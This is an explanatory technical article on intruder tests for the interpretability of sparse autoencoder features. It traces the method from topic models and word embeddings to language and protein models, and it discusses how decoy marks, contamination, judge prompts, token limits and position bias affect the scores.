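# Intruder tests for the interpretability of sparse autoencoder features

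## What does an intruder test ask about a feature?

An intruder test measures whether people can make sense of a single component inside a neural network. A judge, either a person or a language model, reads five short excerpts of text. The component was active somewhere in four of them and inactive throughout the fifth, the intruder, which the judge has to identify. Suppose the excerpts contain "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "2 g of sand", "10 days since" and "the dog was walking". Most readers will pick the dog straight away, and they can do so before they find a phrase such as "units of measurement" for what the other four have in common. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) introduces the test with examples of this kind. It takes the idea from older studies of topic models and word embeddings and applies it to the features of sparse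 autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside language models.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each position in the list is roughly one neuron. Neurons are usually polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Because of this, collecting the texts on which a neuron is most active and looking for what they share tends to fail as a way to study the model.

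Word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that many language programs use to represent whole words, have the same problem, and it is easier to show on a page. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, looked up the words with the most extreme values on single dimensions of GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. The top words on one dimension included "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational". Those on another included "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses".

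The usual explanation for why single neurons look incoherent is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping patterns that add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this addition in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture containing both. If concepts combine by addition and there are more of them than neurons, each neuron contributes to many concepts and looks incoherent when inspected alone.

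A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature (many papers call it a latent), and each column of $D$ is the pattern of activations that the feature contributes when it is active. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most feature activations to zero. Some SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on the small language model SmolLM2 have about 32,000 features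 and keep 32 of them for each token.

The two terms of that sum reward accurate reconstruction from few active features, and neither rewards features that people can understand. Researchers hope that understandable features will emerge anyway, and they often do. But Klindt and colleagues cite proofs that an encoder as simple as the one above cannot recover the underlying concepts as well as better methods could, and they suggest that this may be why different SAEs do not always find the same features. Researchers therefore need to check whether the features are understandable, and with tens of thousands in a single SAE, they need a procedure that requires little human labour.

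### Scoring a feature through a description

The standard procedure grew out of work on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in the much older GPT-2 and then measured how good the descriptions were. Other researchers carried the method over to SAE features. It goes in three steps:

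- Run a large body of text through the model and collect excerpts on which the feature is active.
- Show a sample of these excerpts to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they share.
- Give the description to a language model acting as scorer, along with other excerpts, and have it predict where the feature is active. The closer the predictions come to the recorded activations, the higher the score.

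The last step has several versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active at a particular token. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it is given an excerpt with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. Simulation came first and is expensive because it needs a large model to give meaningful results. Detection and fuzzing are attempts to simplify the task.

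An example in the fuzzing instructions of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Paulo, Belrose and others, shows how fuzzing differs from detection. The feature's description is about positions in American football, particularly the tight end. One sample sentence has the words "tight end" highlighted in front of a player's name. Another is also about football, specifically coaches of the offensive line, but the highlighted words are "about" and "men". A scorer doing detection might reasonably accept both sentences, but one doing fuzzing should reject the second because the instructions require every highlighted token to fit the description.

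A feature can score badly for several reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. The feature may be coherent but its description too narrow. For example, if the explainer is shown only kilograms and tons for the units-of-measurement feature, it may write "weights", and the scorer will then reject "10 days since", even though the feature is active there. Or the description may be right, but the scorer, a small model, misapplies it. The feature may also be polysemantic, in which case no short description would have worked.

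A description can also be too narrow or too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) takes the strict view that describing a neuron by a concept means claiming that the neuron is active on all strings that refer to the concept and on no others. By that standard, "weights" is too narrow for our feature, which is also active on other strings, and "numbers" is presumably too broad, since many numbers are not measurements.

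This problem has come up in practice. OpenAI said in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. Scores rose when OpenAI had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions, which left the neurons unchanged. Larger explainer models did better than smaller ones, though even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. But scores also rose when OpenAI trained models with a different activation function, the rule that sets a neuron's output, and this changed the neurons themselves. Because all of these factors affect the score, it is an unreliable measure of any one of them.

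Teams can also make different choices at each step. *Group-SAE* (2024) showed its explainer twenty excerpts per feature, ten on which the feature was active and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long, and used the same Gemini model as explainer and scorer. Paulo and Belrose point out that researchers must also decide whether the explainer may reason step by step before answering, how to mark the active tokens, and whether the description should be one sentence or a paragraph with examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) claims in its subtitle that such choices dominate the variance of the scores. If that is right, a difference in scores between SAEs from two papers may mostly reflect differences in the prompts.

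### Interpretability without a description

Paulo and Belrose leave the description out, partly because this removes a whole layer of prompts and settings. They also disagree with the assumption behind explanation-based scoring that an interpretable feature must have a meaning "succinctly expressible in words", which they find in other people's papers and in one of their own earlier ones. They instead consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that do not, without having to say how.

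The two definitions give different results for features that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. A reader may see at once that four sentences have the same slightly official tone, yet struggle to write a description that would let someone else sort new sentences correctly. Such a feature scores badly and counts as hard to interpret under the older definition, but counts as interpretable under Paulo and Belrose's.

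*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) defines interpretability slightly differently in its two versions. The preprint required that a human can "*intuitively* understand its meaning" and thereby tell the two kinds of example apart. The 2026 conference version requires only that they can tell the examples apart. This definition is easier to test, because a feature now counts as interpretable if the judge can sort the examples, but it is also weaker. Under the earlier wording, a good score was evidence that the judge had grasped what the feature means, and a critic could ask whether that evidence was any good.

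Klindt and colleagues, alluding to Wittgenstein, defend testing behaviour. They argue that understanding is a difficult philosophical concept, but one can still find out whether a person has understood something by setting a task that requires it. That seems right, but the defence does not apply if a judge can pick the intruder by some trick without grasping the feature, because the task then does not require understanding.

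There is also some evidence that a label helps people spot an intruder. *Word Equations* (2020) describes a method for building word embeddings whose dimensions have labels, such as "ant". It reports a test in which people looked for the intruder among five words, either with the label as a hint or without it. People did better with the hint, though the result leaves some doubt (p = 0.040). A person may therefore fail to see what a group of examples has in common until somebody names it. A feature of that sort would do badly in an intruder test but well in a test that supplies a good description, and it would be odd to call it uninterpretable.

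People who work with features usually still want a description in words. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses features to audit language models and presents each one to the auditor with a description, examples and interventions. An intruder test can show whether a feature has something to describe before anyone spends effort describing it, but it doesn't supply the description.

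Leaving out the description rules out a bad explainer as the cause of a low score, but the judge may still be at fault. A weak judge will miss intruders that a careful reader would catch. Paulo and Belrose treat human judgment as the gold standard and accept language models as judges only to the extent that their answers agree with people's.

### From odd words to odd excerpts

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder test for topic models, statistical models that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. Each topic is a list of probabilities over words, and researchers often printed the most probable words of a few topics to show that they made sense. But they mostly evaluated the models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents it has not seen, and nobody had checked with people whether the topics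 meant anything.

Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic, added a sixth, shuffled them and asked people to find the word that did not belong. In the list dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, nearly everyone will choose "apple". In car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire, no word stands out, so people guess. A topic's score was the share of people who found the added word. That word had to have a low probability in the topic under test and a high probability in some other topic, because people might otherwise have picked it just for being rare. Paulo and Belrose follow the same principle by taking their intruders from excerpts that activate other features.

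The study covered three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, on articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia, and eight online workers did each task. Its best-known result is that models with a higher held-out likelihood, the conventional measure, tended to score lower with people. The correlated topic model generally did best at predicting unseen documents but worst with people. Chang and colleagues suggest a possible reason that has more to do with the test than with the topics. This model finds themes that go together, so the added word may have come from a closely related theme and been hard to spot. Even so, the lesson applies fairly directly to sparse autoencoders. Reconstruction error, like held-out likelihood, measures how well a model fits its data, and a model can fit well without its parts making sense to people.

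A topic can score low even when people are not guessing. One topic from the New York Times articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". The first four words formed a group that "taxis" did not fit, so seven out of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder. Because "taxis" belonged to the topic, their answers were wrong and the topic scored close to zero.

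Researchers on word embeddings then took up the test. One of their models, SPINE, is itself a sparse autoencoder, but it works on the embeddings of single words, turning the 300 dimensions of GloVe, or of the similar word2vec, into 1,000 sparse ones. Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 dimensions of each SPINE model. Each question contained a dimension's four top words and one intruder, the format that Paulo and Belrose later used for excerpts. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. On the original GloVe dimensions, people found the intruder 23% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. On the SPINE dimensions, they found it 68% of the time. For word2vec the figures were 26% and 75%.

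These percentages are hard to compare across studies. According to Klindt and colleagues, Faruqui and colleagues reported 57% on ordinary embeddings and 71% on sparse ones made with their 2015 method. When Subramanian and colleagues tested embeddings made with the same method, they got 28% starting from GloVe and 42% starting from word2vec. The embeddings, the vocabulary and the people all differ, and any of these could account for the gap. Researchers still use the test despite this. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls word intrusion the de facto evaluation of interpretability in its field and uses SPINE as its baseline.

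Words shown without context can make an intruder test ambiguous. Klindt and colleagues give the example of apple, orange, android. Someone thinking of fruit will remove "android", someone thinking of phone software will remove "orange", and neither is wrong. Test takers have to infer from the other items which similarity counts, and a short list may not make that clear.

A slightly different task became common in research on vision networks. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images that activate one unit of an image classifier very strongly or very weakly, with each group on its own side of the screen. Participants had to say which of two new images activates the unit strongly. Unlike someone looking for an intruder, they knew from the start which references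 belong together. They were right 92% of the time with natural photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images, which researchers generate to show what a unit responds to. Chance is 50%, and people scored close to that without references, so they could not reliably answer from the two new images alone.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task on 767 units from nine vision networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. They defined a unit's interpretability score as the share of correct answers, which is how Paulo and Belrose score a feature. Scores with natural references were around 80% for all nine networks, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved them. In the main experiment, the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the whole dataset. On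 two of the networks, the researchers also tried a slightly harder version with somewhat less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell nearly to chance. Units with high scores in the main experiment did not reliably score well in the harder version. Participants had apparently learned what activates a unit most strongly but not much about the rest of its behaviour, which is a good reason to test a feature on weak activations as well as strong ones.

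Paulo and Belrose changed the material again, from single words to excerpts of 32 tokens. A topic or an embedding dimension assigns each word one fixed value, so a list of top words is a fair sample of it. A feature in a language model can be active on a word in one sentence and inactive on the same word in the next, because the activations that feed it depend on the surrounding text. Their own reason for using excerpts is that a significant number of features are active on more than one token in a context, sometimes on several adjacent ones. A feature that is active on the whole of "6 hours 40 min", for example, would be hard to represent with a single word.

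In the longer format, a judge who sees 32 tokens does not know which of them matter, so Paulo and Belrose highlight the active ones. They also have to highlight something in the intruder, or it would stand out for having no marks. Jedryszek and Crook had the same need in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the test to a protein model and uses windows of 33 amino-acid residues as excerpts. Excerpts also contain far more for a judge to notice. Chang and colleagues could tell their participants to attend to the meanings of the words and ignore spelling and grammar, and six bare words offered little else to look at. An excerpt has a subject, a style and a source, as well as the highlighted tokens and whatever they have in common, and a judge can find the intruder by any of these.

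## How is an intruder trial built?

To prevent such shortcuts, the trial's builder must make the intruder resemble the four activating examples in everything except the feature under test. The marks that show where the feature is active are especially hard to get right. Researchers working on a protein model found that if they placed the intruder's marks at random, a rule based only on the marks' positions would find the intruder in four out of five trials.

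### From a corpus to five excerpts

Paulo and Belrose take text from the SAE's training corpus, run it through the language model and the SAE, and record which features are active on which tokens and how strongly. Their scoring code is part of delphi, a software library from their research group, EleutherAI. The library's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, recommends recording activations over at least 10 million tokens, and its sample code gives the model 256 tokens at a time.

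The choice of text and the batch length affect which features can have a score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives figures for an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. Over 10 million tokens of the RedPajama-v2 dataset, in batches of 256 tokens, about 15% of the features in a layer were never active, and about 30% were active no more than 200 times. With batches of 1,024 tokens, only 5% were never active. With 256-token batches from a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. Two teams trying to test every feature of the same SAE could therefore test different sets of features.

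Paulo and Belrose next sort a feature's activating examples by activation strength and divide them into deciles. For each trial, they pick one decile at random and draw all four activating examples from it. If a feature has 400 activating examples, each decile holds 40, and a trial uses four of those. Using a single decile lets them score weak and strong activations separately and compare them. It probably also makes the trials fairer. If three examples activated the feature strongly and the fourth only weakly, a judge might reasonably mistake the fourth for the intruder.

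Trials on a rare feature are less independent because they reuse the same activating examples. A feature with 200 activating examples has only 20 per decile, and a judge who answers 100 trials on it, with four activating examples in each, sees each example twice on average. Paulo and Belrose do not give a minimum number of examples.

The intruder comes from excerpts that activate other features but not the one under test. The first condition excludes almost nothing, because an SAE that keeps 32 features per token has active features in every excerpt. The second excludes more. With 32 of about 32,000 features active on each token, the average feature is active on one token in a thousand. If those tokens were spread evenly through the corpus, about 3% of 32-token excerpts would contain one. Without the second condition, roughly one intruder in thirty would therefore activate the tested feature,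 and the share would be higher for common features.

Delphi can also look for non-activating excerpts that a text embedding model rates as close in meaning to the activating ones. According to the documentation, this helps in writing descriptions. Using these excerpts as intruders would make a trial harder, so the scores would not be comparable with those from trials without them.

All five excerpts are 32 tokens long, so the judge can't identify the intruder by its length. This limit also means that the judge sees less text than the language model did. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* warns that its descriptions, also based on 32-token excerpts, probably miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. Intruder tests should have the same problem, since a feature that is active because of something said a hundred tokens earlier may look arbitrary to the judge and therefore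 get a low score.

Paulo and Belrose put double angle brackets around every active token in the four activating examples. In the intruder, they put the same brackets around randomly chosen tokens. The number of tokens they mark there is the average number marked in the activating examples, rounded down. The judge receives the five excerpts as a numbered list and answers with the number of the one it thinks is the intruder. The excerpts have to be in random order, or the intruder's position would be a clue.

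### One trial worked through

The following invented trial is for a feature that activates on units of measurement. Its excerpts are shorter than real ones, and bold type replaces the brackets.

1. Store the vaccine at 4 **degrees** **Celsius** until the day of use.
2. The pipe runs for 12 **km** under the bay.
3. The committee will meet again **after** the summer break.
4. Add 300 **grams** of flour and stir.
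5. She finished the race in 2 **hours** 14 **minutes**.

Suppose excerpts 1, 2, 4 and 5 all come from the seventh decile and have two, one, one and two marks. The average of 1.5 rounds down to one, so the intruder gets one mark, placed at random on "after". The intruder activates other features, perhaps one for official bodies, but the units feature is inactive throughout.

A judge who compares the marked words finds a preposition in the third excerpt and units in the other four, and answers 3. But a judge who ignores the marks can also answer 3, because the third excerpt is the only one without a numeral. So a correct answer doesn't show whether the judge connected the feature with units or with numbers. A matched intruder that also contains a numeral, such as "Room 12 will stay closed until the summer", would distinguish between these two possibilities.

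The number of marks also gives some information about which excerpt is the intruder. If the average is taken over the four activating examples in the trial, the intruder's number of marks always falls within their range. Suppose the activating examples have one, two, three and five marks. The average is 2.75, so the intruder gets two. Someone who knew the rule could exclude the excerpts with one and five marks and guess among the other three, which raises the chance of success from 20% to 33%. Language models are unlikely to exploit this, since they start each trial afresh and cannot learn the rule from earlier ones. The human judges, Paulo and Belrose themselves, knew the rule, but nothing suggests that they used it.

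### The same test on a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook measured how much the marks reveal in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 is an open-source model that predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into, as the better-known AlphaFold does. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue and write it as a letter. The intruder test uses residues in place of tokens and short stretches of protein in place of text excerpts. Some features of the SAE are active on a particular amino acid almost wherever it occurs, while others are active on it only in certain places, such as where the protein binds zinc.

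The SAE has 2,048 features and keeps 256 of them for each residue, a far larger share than in the language model SAEs. The average feature has a nonzero activation on one residue in eight, or about four in a stretch of 33. Many features would have few stretches without any activation, so "active" needs a threshold. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as active, or firing, on a residue if its activation reaches 60% of its maximum.

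The trials use 196,175 residues from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins. For each feature, a window covers the residue in a protein where the feature's activation peaks and the 16 residues on either side. The windows are sorted into deciles. The lowest decile is set aside as a source of negative proteins, and up to eight windows are kept from each of the others. A trial uses four windows from a single decile, each from a different protein. Each remaining decile that has windows gets six trials, which gives 24 to 54 per feature and 5,640 for the 141 features in the study.

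The intruder is a window around the peak of another feature, taken from a protein that supplied none of the windows kept for the feature under test. In the genuine windows, Jedryszek and Crook mark every residue whose activation exceeds 60% of the peak in that window. The judge also gets the proteins' names and a few database annotations. Text trials do not include this information.

### How marks give the intruder away

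Jedryszek and Crook found that the simplest way to mark the intruder, placing as many marks at random as the genuine windows have, would ruin the test. Genuine windows are centred on the activation peak, so their central residue always has a mark, whereas random marks usually miss the centre of the intruder. A rule that picks the window with an unmarked centre was right in 80.4% of trials, without any information about the amino acids.

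A short calculation shows when this cue is strong. Suppose the windows have $L$ positions and the intruder has $m$ random marks. The marks miss the centre with probability $1 - m/L$, and the rule is then always right. If a mark does land on the centre, the rule can only guess among the five windows. Its expected accuracy is

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{L}\right)+\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{m}{L} \;=\; 1-\frac{4m}{5L}.$$

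With 33 positions, an accuracy of 0.804 would be consistent with an average of about eight marks per window. Fewer marks make the cue stronger. If a text feature were active on a single token, always at the same position in excerpts of 32 tokens, the rule would be right 97.5% of the time.

Jedryszek and Crook remove the cue by copying a real pattern of marks onto the intruder. The pattern comes from another window of the feature being tested, which the judge does not see in that trial. If that window has marks at positions 15, 17 and 18, they delete the intruder's own marks and mark its positions 15, 17 and 18 instead. The intruder's marks are then as close to the centre, and as tightly grouped, as those of a genuine window. The intruder keeps its own residues, so the judge can still use the residues under the marks to identify it. With copied marks, a rule that used only the marks' positions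 identified the intruder in 20.4% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing.

A common kind of control would not have detected the flaw. Jedryszek and Crook also gave the judge trials with five windows from five different features. These trials have no right answer, and accuracy was close to chance, as it should be. But each window keeps its own genuine marks, so the trials contain no decoys and cannot test whether decoys stand out. Detecting the flaw requires a rule that uses only the marks.

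Text trials have the same flaw if they combine random decoy marks with excerpts that always have the strongest token in the middle. Paulo and Belrose use random marks, but they don't give the active token's position in either version of their paper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* used an earlier version of delphi, and the active tokens could be anywhere in the 32-token excerpts given to the explainer. Excerpts cut that way would avoid the flaw. In the current version, a component with adjustable settings, the constructor, cuts the excerpts, and the documentation doesn't specify a position either. Delphi users can check their own trials by counting how often the middle token of an activating example is marked.

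In the published scores, human accuracy was below 30% on about one feature in seven. It would probably have been higher if the marks gave the intruder away in nearly every trial and people had noticed. A language model might still pick up a cue that people overlook.

Random marks can also stand out in text because of their spacing. If a feature is typically active on three tokens in a row, each of its activating examples has three adjacent marks. Three marks placed at random among 32 tokens are all adjacent only 0.6% of the time, so the intruder's marks would almost always look scattered. Copying a real pattern would fix this as well. Paulo and Belrose do not report how often the marks alone would identify the intruder, so it is hard to tell how much this raises the scores of such features.

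Fuzzing scores may need the same check. According to the *eleuther_fuzz* entry on Neuronpedia, a public website about model features, EleutherAI's fuzzing method also highlights random tokens in non-activating excerpts, in the same proportion as in activating ones. A scorer might then recognise a genuine pattern of highlights without using the description.

### A smaller cue that the judge did use

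Copying marks left one difference between the intruder and the four genuine windows in the protein trials. The intruder may have more or fewer marks, because the window that supplies them can come from a different decile. A rule that picks the window whose number of marks is furthest from the median of the five was right in 24.2% of trials, only slightly better than guessing. The judge, a language model, still benefited from the difference. It was right in 48% of the 898 trials where the intruder's number of marks was the unique outlier, compared with 32% of the rest.

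Jedryszek and Crook give two reasons to doubt that these trials were simply easier. The difference persisted when they compared trials of the same feature, and rules based only on which amino acids have marks did worse on the 898 trials than on the others. They estimate that the cue contributes about 0.03 of the judge's overall accuracy of 0.343. Guessing gives 0.2, so the cue accounts for nearly a fifth of the judge's accuracy above chance. Taking the copied marks from the same decile would presumably remove most of the cue, though each decile would then need at least five windows.

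### Intruders that activate the feature

An intruder can also be faulty because the feature is active in it. Paulo and Belrose exclude this by definition, but Jedryszek and Crook require only that the intruder's protein supplied none of the windows they kept for the feature. They keep at most eight windows from each of nine deciles, for a maximum of 72. If a feature fires in more than 72 proteins, some of those proteins supply no kept window and can still be used as intruders. The feature fired somewhere in the intruder in 329 of the 5,640 trials (5.8%). These trials were concentrated among the features that fire most often, which the 72-window limit would explain.

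The judge was right in 38.3% of the contaminated trials and 34.0% of the clean ones, although one would expect contaminated trials to be harder. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Leaving out the contaminated trials changed the overall accuracy only from 0.343 to 0.340, and a feature's share of contaminated trials was unrelated to its score. One likely reason contamination had so little effect is that the intruder's marks come from another window, so they usually direct the judge to residues where the feature is not active.

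Contamination was far above average for feature 915, affecting 22 of its 24 trials. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as interpretable if its accuracy is at least 0.5, and feature 915 reached that level only when they excluded the contaminated trials. That left just two trials, so its score means little either way. Researchers who report scores for individual features should therefore check each one for contamination.

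### What a paper needs to state

Two teams can both use four activating examples and one intruder and still be running quite different tests. For others to reproduce the scores, a paper needs to give at least the following details:

- **The text and the features.** Besides the corpus and the length of the batches, readers need to know which features the researchers left out. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 features from a band of fairly low activation frequency. They required each feature to fire in at least ten proteins and discarded those that were active too densely, which left 141.
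- **The threshold for activity.** Marking tokens and checking intruders can require different thresholds. In the protein trials, a mark depends on the peak of the window, while firing depends on the feature's maximum over the whole corpus. A weak window can therefore have marks on residues where the feature does not officially fire.
- **The deciles.** An excerpt with several active tokens could be ranked by its strongest activation or by the average. The ten groups could contain equal numbers of examples or cover equal ranges of activation strength, in which case the top groups may be nearly empty.
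- **The excerpts and the intruder.** This includes the length of the excerpts, the position of the strongest token, the pool that supplies the intruders, and any names or annotations that the judge sees.
- **The decoy marks.** The paper should state how many there are and how the researchers place them, along with the accuracy of a rule that uses only the marks.

Researchers should also save every trial exactly as the judge saw it. In an earlier analysis of contamination, Jedryszek and Crook matched the judge's answers to trials they had rebuilt with an outdated method for making intruders. The contaminated trials appeared to differ significantly from the clean ones, but the significant difference disappeared once they used the trials the judge had actually answered.

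## How is the judge set up, and how are its answers scored?

Jedryszek and Crook tried their protein test on 20 features that each respond to one amino acid, which should be among the easiest features to recognise. The judge found the intruder in only 17% of trials, about chance. When they allowed it a longer answer, it found the intruder in 97%. The features were the same, so the low score was due only to how they had set up the judge.

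### Instructions for a language model

Paulo and Belrose use a few-shot prompt, which begins with solved examples of the task. They made up these examples instead of taking them from real features. The numbered excerpts come next, and the judge answers with a single number, so a program can check the answer. Each trial starts in a fresh context, so a judge that answers 100 trials on the units-of-measurement feature has to work out from scratch each time what the excerpts have in common.

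In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook give the judge no solved examples. They instead tell it that four of the five windows share a pattern, which could be the same amino acid, a biochemical property such as charge or size, or something about the surrounding sequence or structure. They ask it to reason briefly, starting with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid, and to write the intruder's number on the final line. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, so repeating a trial would mostly produce the same answer. A more precise score therefore requires new trials.

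Telling the judge to start from the simplest explanation helps because any four excerpts have something in common, and a judge that looks for elaborate patterns may find one that excludes the wrong excerpt. But the instruction can also affect which features pass. A judge that stops at the amino acid will do well on features that respond to a particular amino acid, but may never consider the surroundings that distinguish a more specific feature. Jedryszek and Crook's judge relied heavily on amino-acid identity, and they think their wording probably strengthened that reliance. Solved examples could have a similar effect in text trials if most of them depended on the highlighted word.

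The judge may also rely on the names and database annotations that come with each window. For example, one feature is active on a particular histidine in protein kinases, a family of enzymes, and the annotations beside one of its windows include "protein kinase". If all four genuine windows have that annotation and the intruder does not, the judge can answer without looking at the sequence. Jedryszek and Crook found that including the annotations made almost no difference, but they tested this on features for single amino acids, which a judge can recognise without annotations.

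### Instructions for people

Paulo and Belrose were the human judges and answered 10 to 20 trials per feature on average, and as few as 8 for some. Unlike a language model in a fresh context, a person remembers earlier trials, so someone who has seen two trials on units of measurement knows what to look for in the third. To limit this effect, Paulo and Belrose drew the feature at random for each trial, so that trials on the same feature seldom followed one another. They also kept the decile hidden.

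Mixing the features probably doesn't entirely stop people from learning them. Each of the 105 features had 10 to 20 trials, and a person who sees a feature for the tenth time may well recognise it. People were more accurate than the language model on most features, and learning could be part of the reason. Comparing people's accuracy on the first few and last few trials of each feature would show how much learning matters.

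### Testing the judge on known features

The 20 amino-acid features are positive controls, meaning that a working test should score them highly. Jedryszek and Crook first limited the judge's replies to 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words. Their parser, the code that extracts the judge's choice, was written for replies containing only a number. With this setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6, their main judge, scored 0.17 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.13. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 because it tended to reply with just the number. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, all three scored 0.96 or 0.97.

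The longer limit lets the judge finish its answer and also gives it room to reason. The results for Opus give a rough idea of how much each contributed. Opus mostly gave readable answers even under the short limit, so the ten-point rise in its score with the longer one may come from reasoning. Sonnet's score rose by about 80 points, probably mostly because the parser could read more of its answers.

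The wording of the prompt mattered less than the token limit. Three versions scored between 0.957 and 0.967, while an independently written paraphrase scored 0.85. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that the token limit was the critical setting, which seems right. But a drop of more than ten points on such easy features is not trivial, and wording could matter more on harder ones, so a team comparing two SAEs should use the same prompt for both.

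They then ran the test with the longer limit on four kinds of material:

| Material | Amount | Accuracy | Features passing a 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for single amino acids | 20 features | 0.97 | 20 |
| Best features for six structural or functional concepts | 6 features | 0.48 | 5 |
| Randomly chosen features | 13 features | 0.29 | 4 |
| Scrambled trials | 120 trials | 0.17 | not applicable |

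The scrambled trials are a negative control in which the five windows come from five different features. The judge scored close to chance on them, so the test can produce low scores as well as high and middling ones. But the positive controls show only that the judge can recognise amino acids, so a judge could score 0.97 on them and still be unable to recognise a feature that depends on context.

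In text trials, human scores can serve as a positive control for a language model judge. If people find the intruder in 80% of a feature's trials and the model finds it in only 20%, the problem is the model or its instructions, because people can find a pattern in the feature's examples.

### Why a broken judge is easy to miss

The 16-token limit produced an accuracy of 0.17, the same as on the scrambled trials and close to the 20% expected from guessing. Researchers could not have told from this score alone whether the test was broken or the features were meaningless. They would have noticed a fault that made every answer wrong, because accuracy would have been near zero. Jedryszek and Crook say they did not foresee the problem. They built the positive controls only because they became suspicious when every feature in an early pilot scored close to chance. A fault that spoiled a third of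 the answers would have been harder to notice, because clear features would still have scored higher than unclear ones.

Short token limits cause similar problems in other tests of language models. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) studies systems that choose which of several models answers a question. Its limits cut off 65% of the responses on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 57% on a set of medical questions. On MMLU, the parser failed on 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. Researchers comparing judges of different sizes could mistake such a gap for a difference in ability. The paper recommends limits that cut off fewer than 5% of responses.

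Another check is to repeat the test with a higher limit. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) did this in an audit of whether models had already seen benchmark questions, and its conclusion did not change. For an intruder test, rerunning a few hundred trials with twice the limit would be enough to reveal a large effect.

Even 512 tokens may be too few for hard features. In the main protein run of 5,640 trials, answers averaged about 460 tokens, and Jedryszek and Crook report that the judge's answers for ambiguous features ran up to the limit. If an answer is cut off before its final line, the judge's choice may be lost, which would lower the scores of hard features most. The scrambled trials suggest that the loss was not severe. If half of those answers had been lost and counted as wrong, accuracy would have been about 10% instead of 17%. But 120 trials are too few to rule out a smaller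 loss.

### The order of the excerpts

The protein judge was right in 28% of trials when the intruder came first and in 40% when it came last, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 2 \times 10^{-8}$). Such a bias is common when language models answer multiple-choice questions, but the preferred positions vary between models, so a bias measured in one judge can't be assumed in another. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that, with five options, GPT-4o mini and the Llama models tended to choose the first, while Claude 3 Haiku preferred the fourth or last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Paulo and Belrose compared with people, chose the middle positions relatively often.

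In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every MMLU question in the same position, repeated this for all four positions, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. Asking a model to reason step by step usually narrowed the gap, but adding solved examples sometimes widened it. When models had to answer directly, five solved examples raised the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.3 to 56.9 points for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues suggest that the right answers in such examples may be unevenly spread over the positions. The intruder's position should therefore vary across the solved examples in a few-shot prompt for an intruder test.

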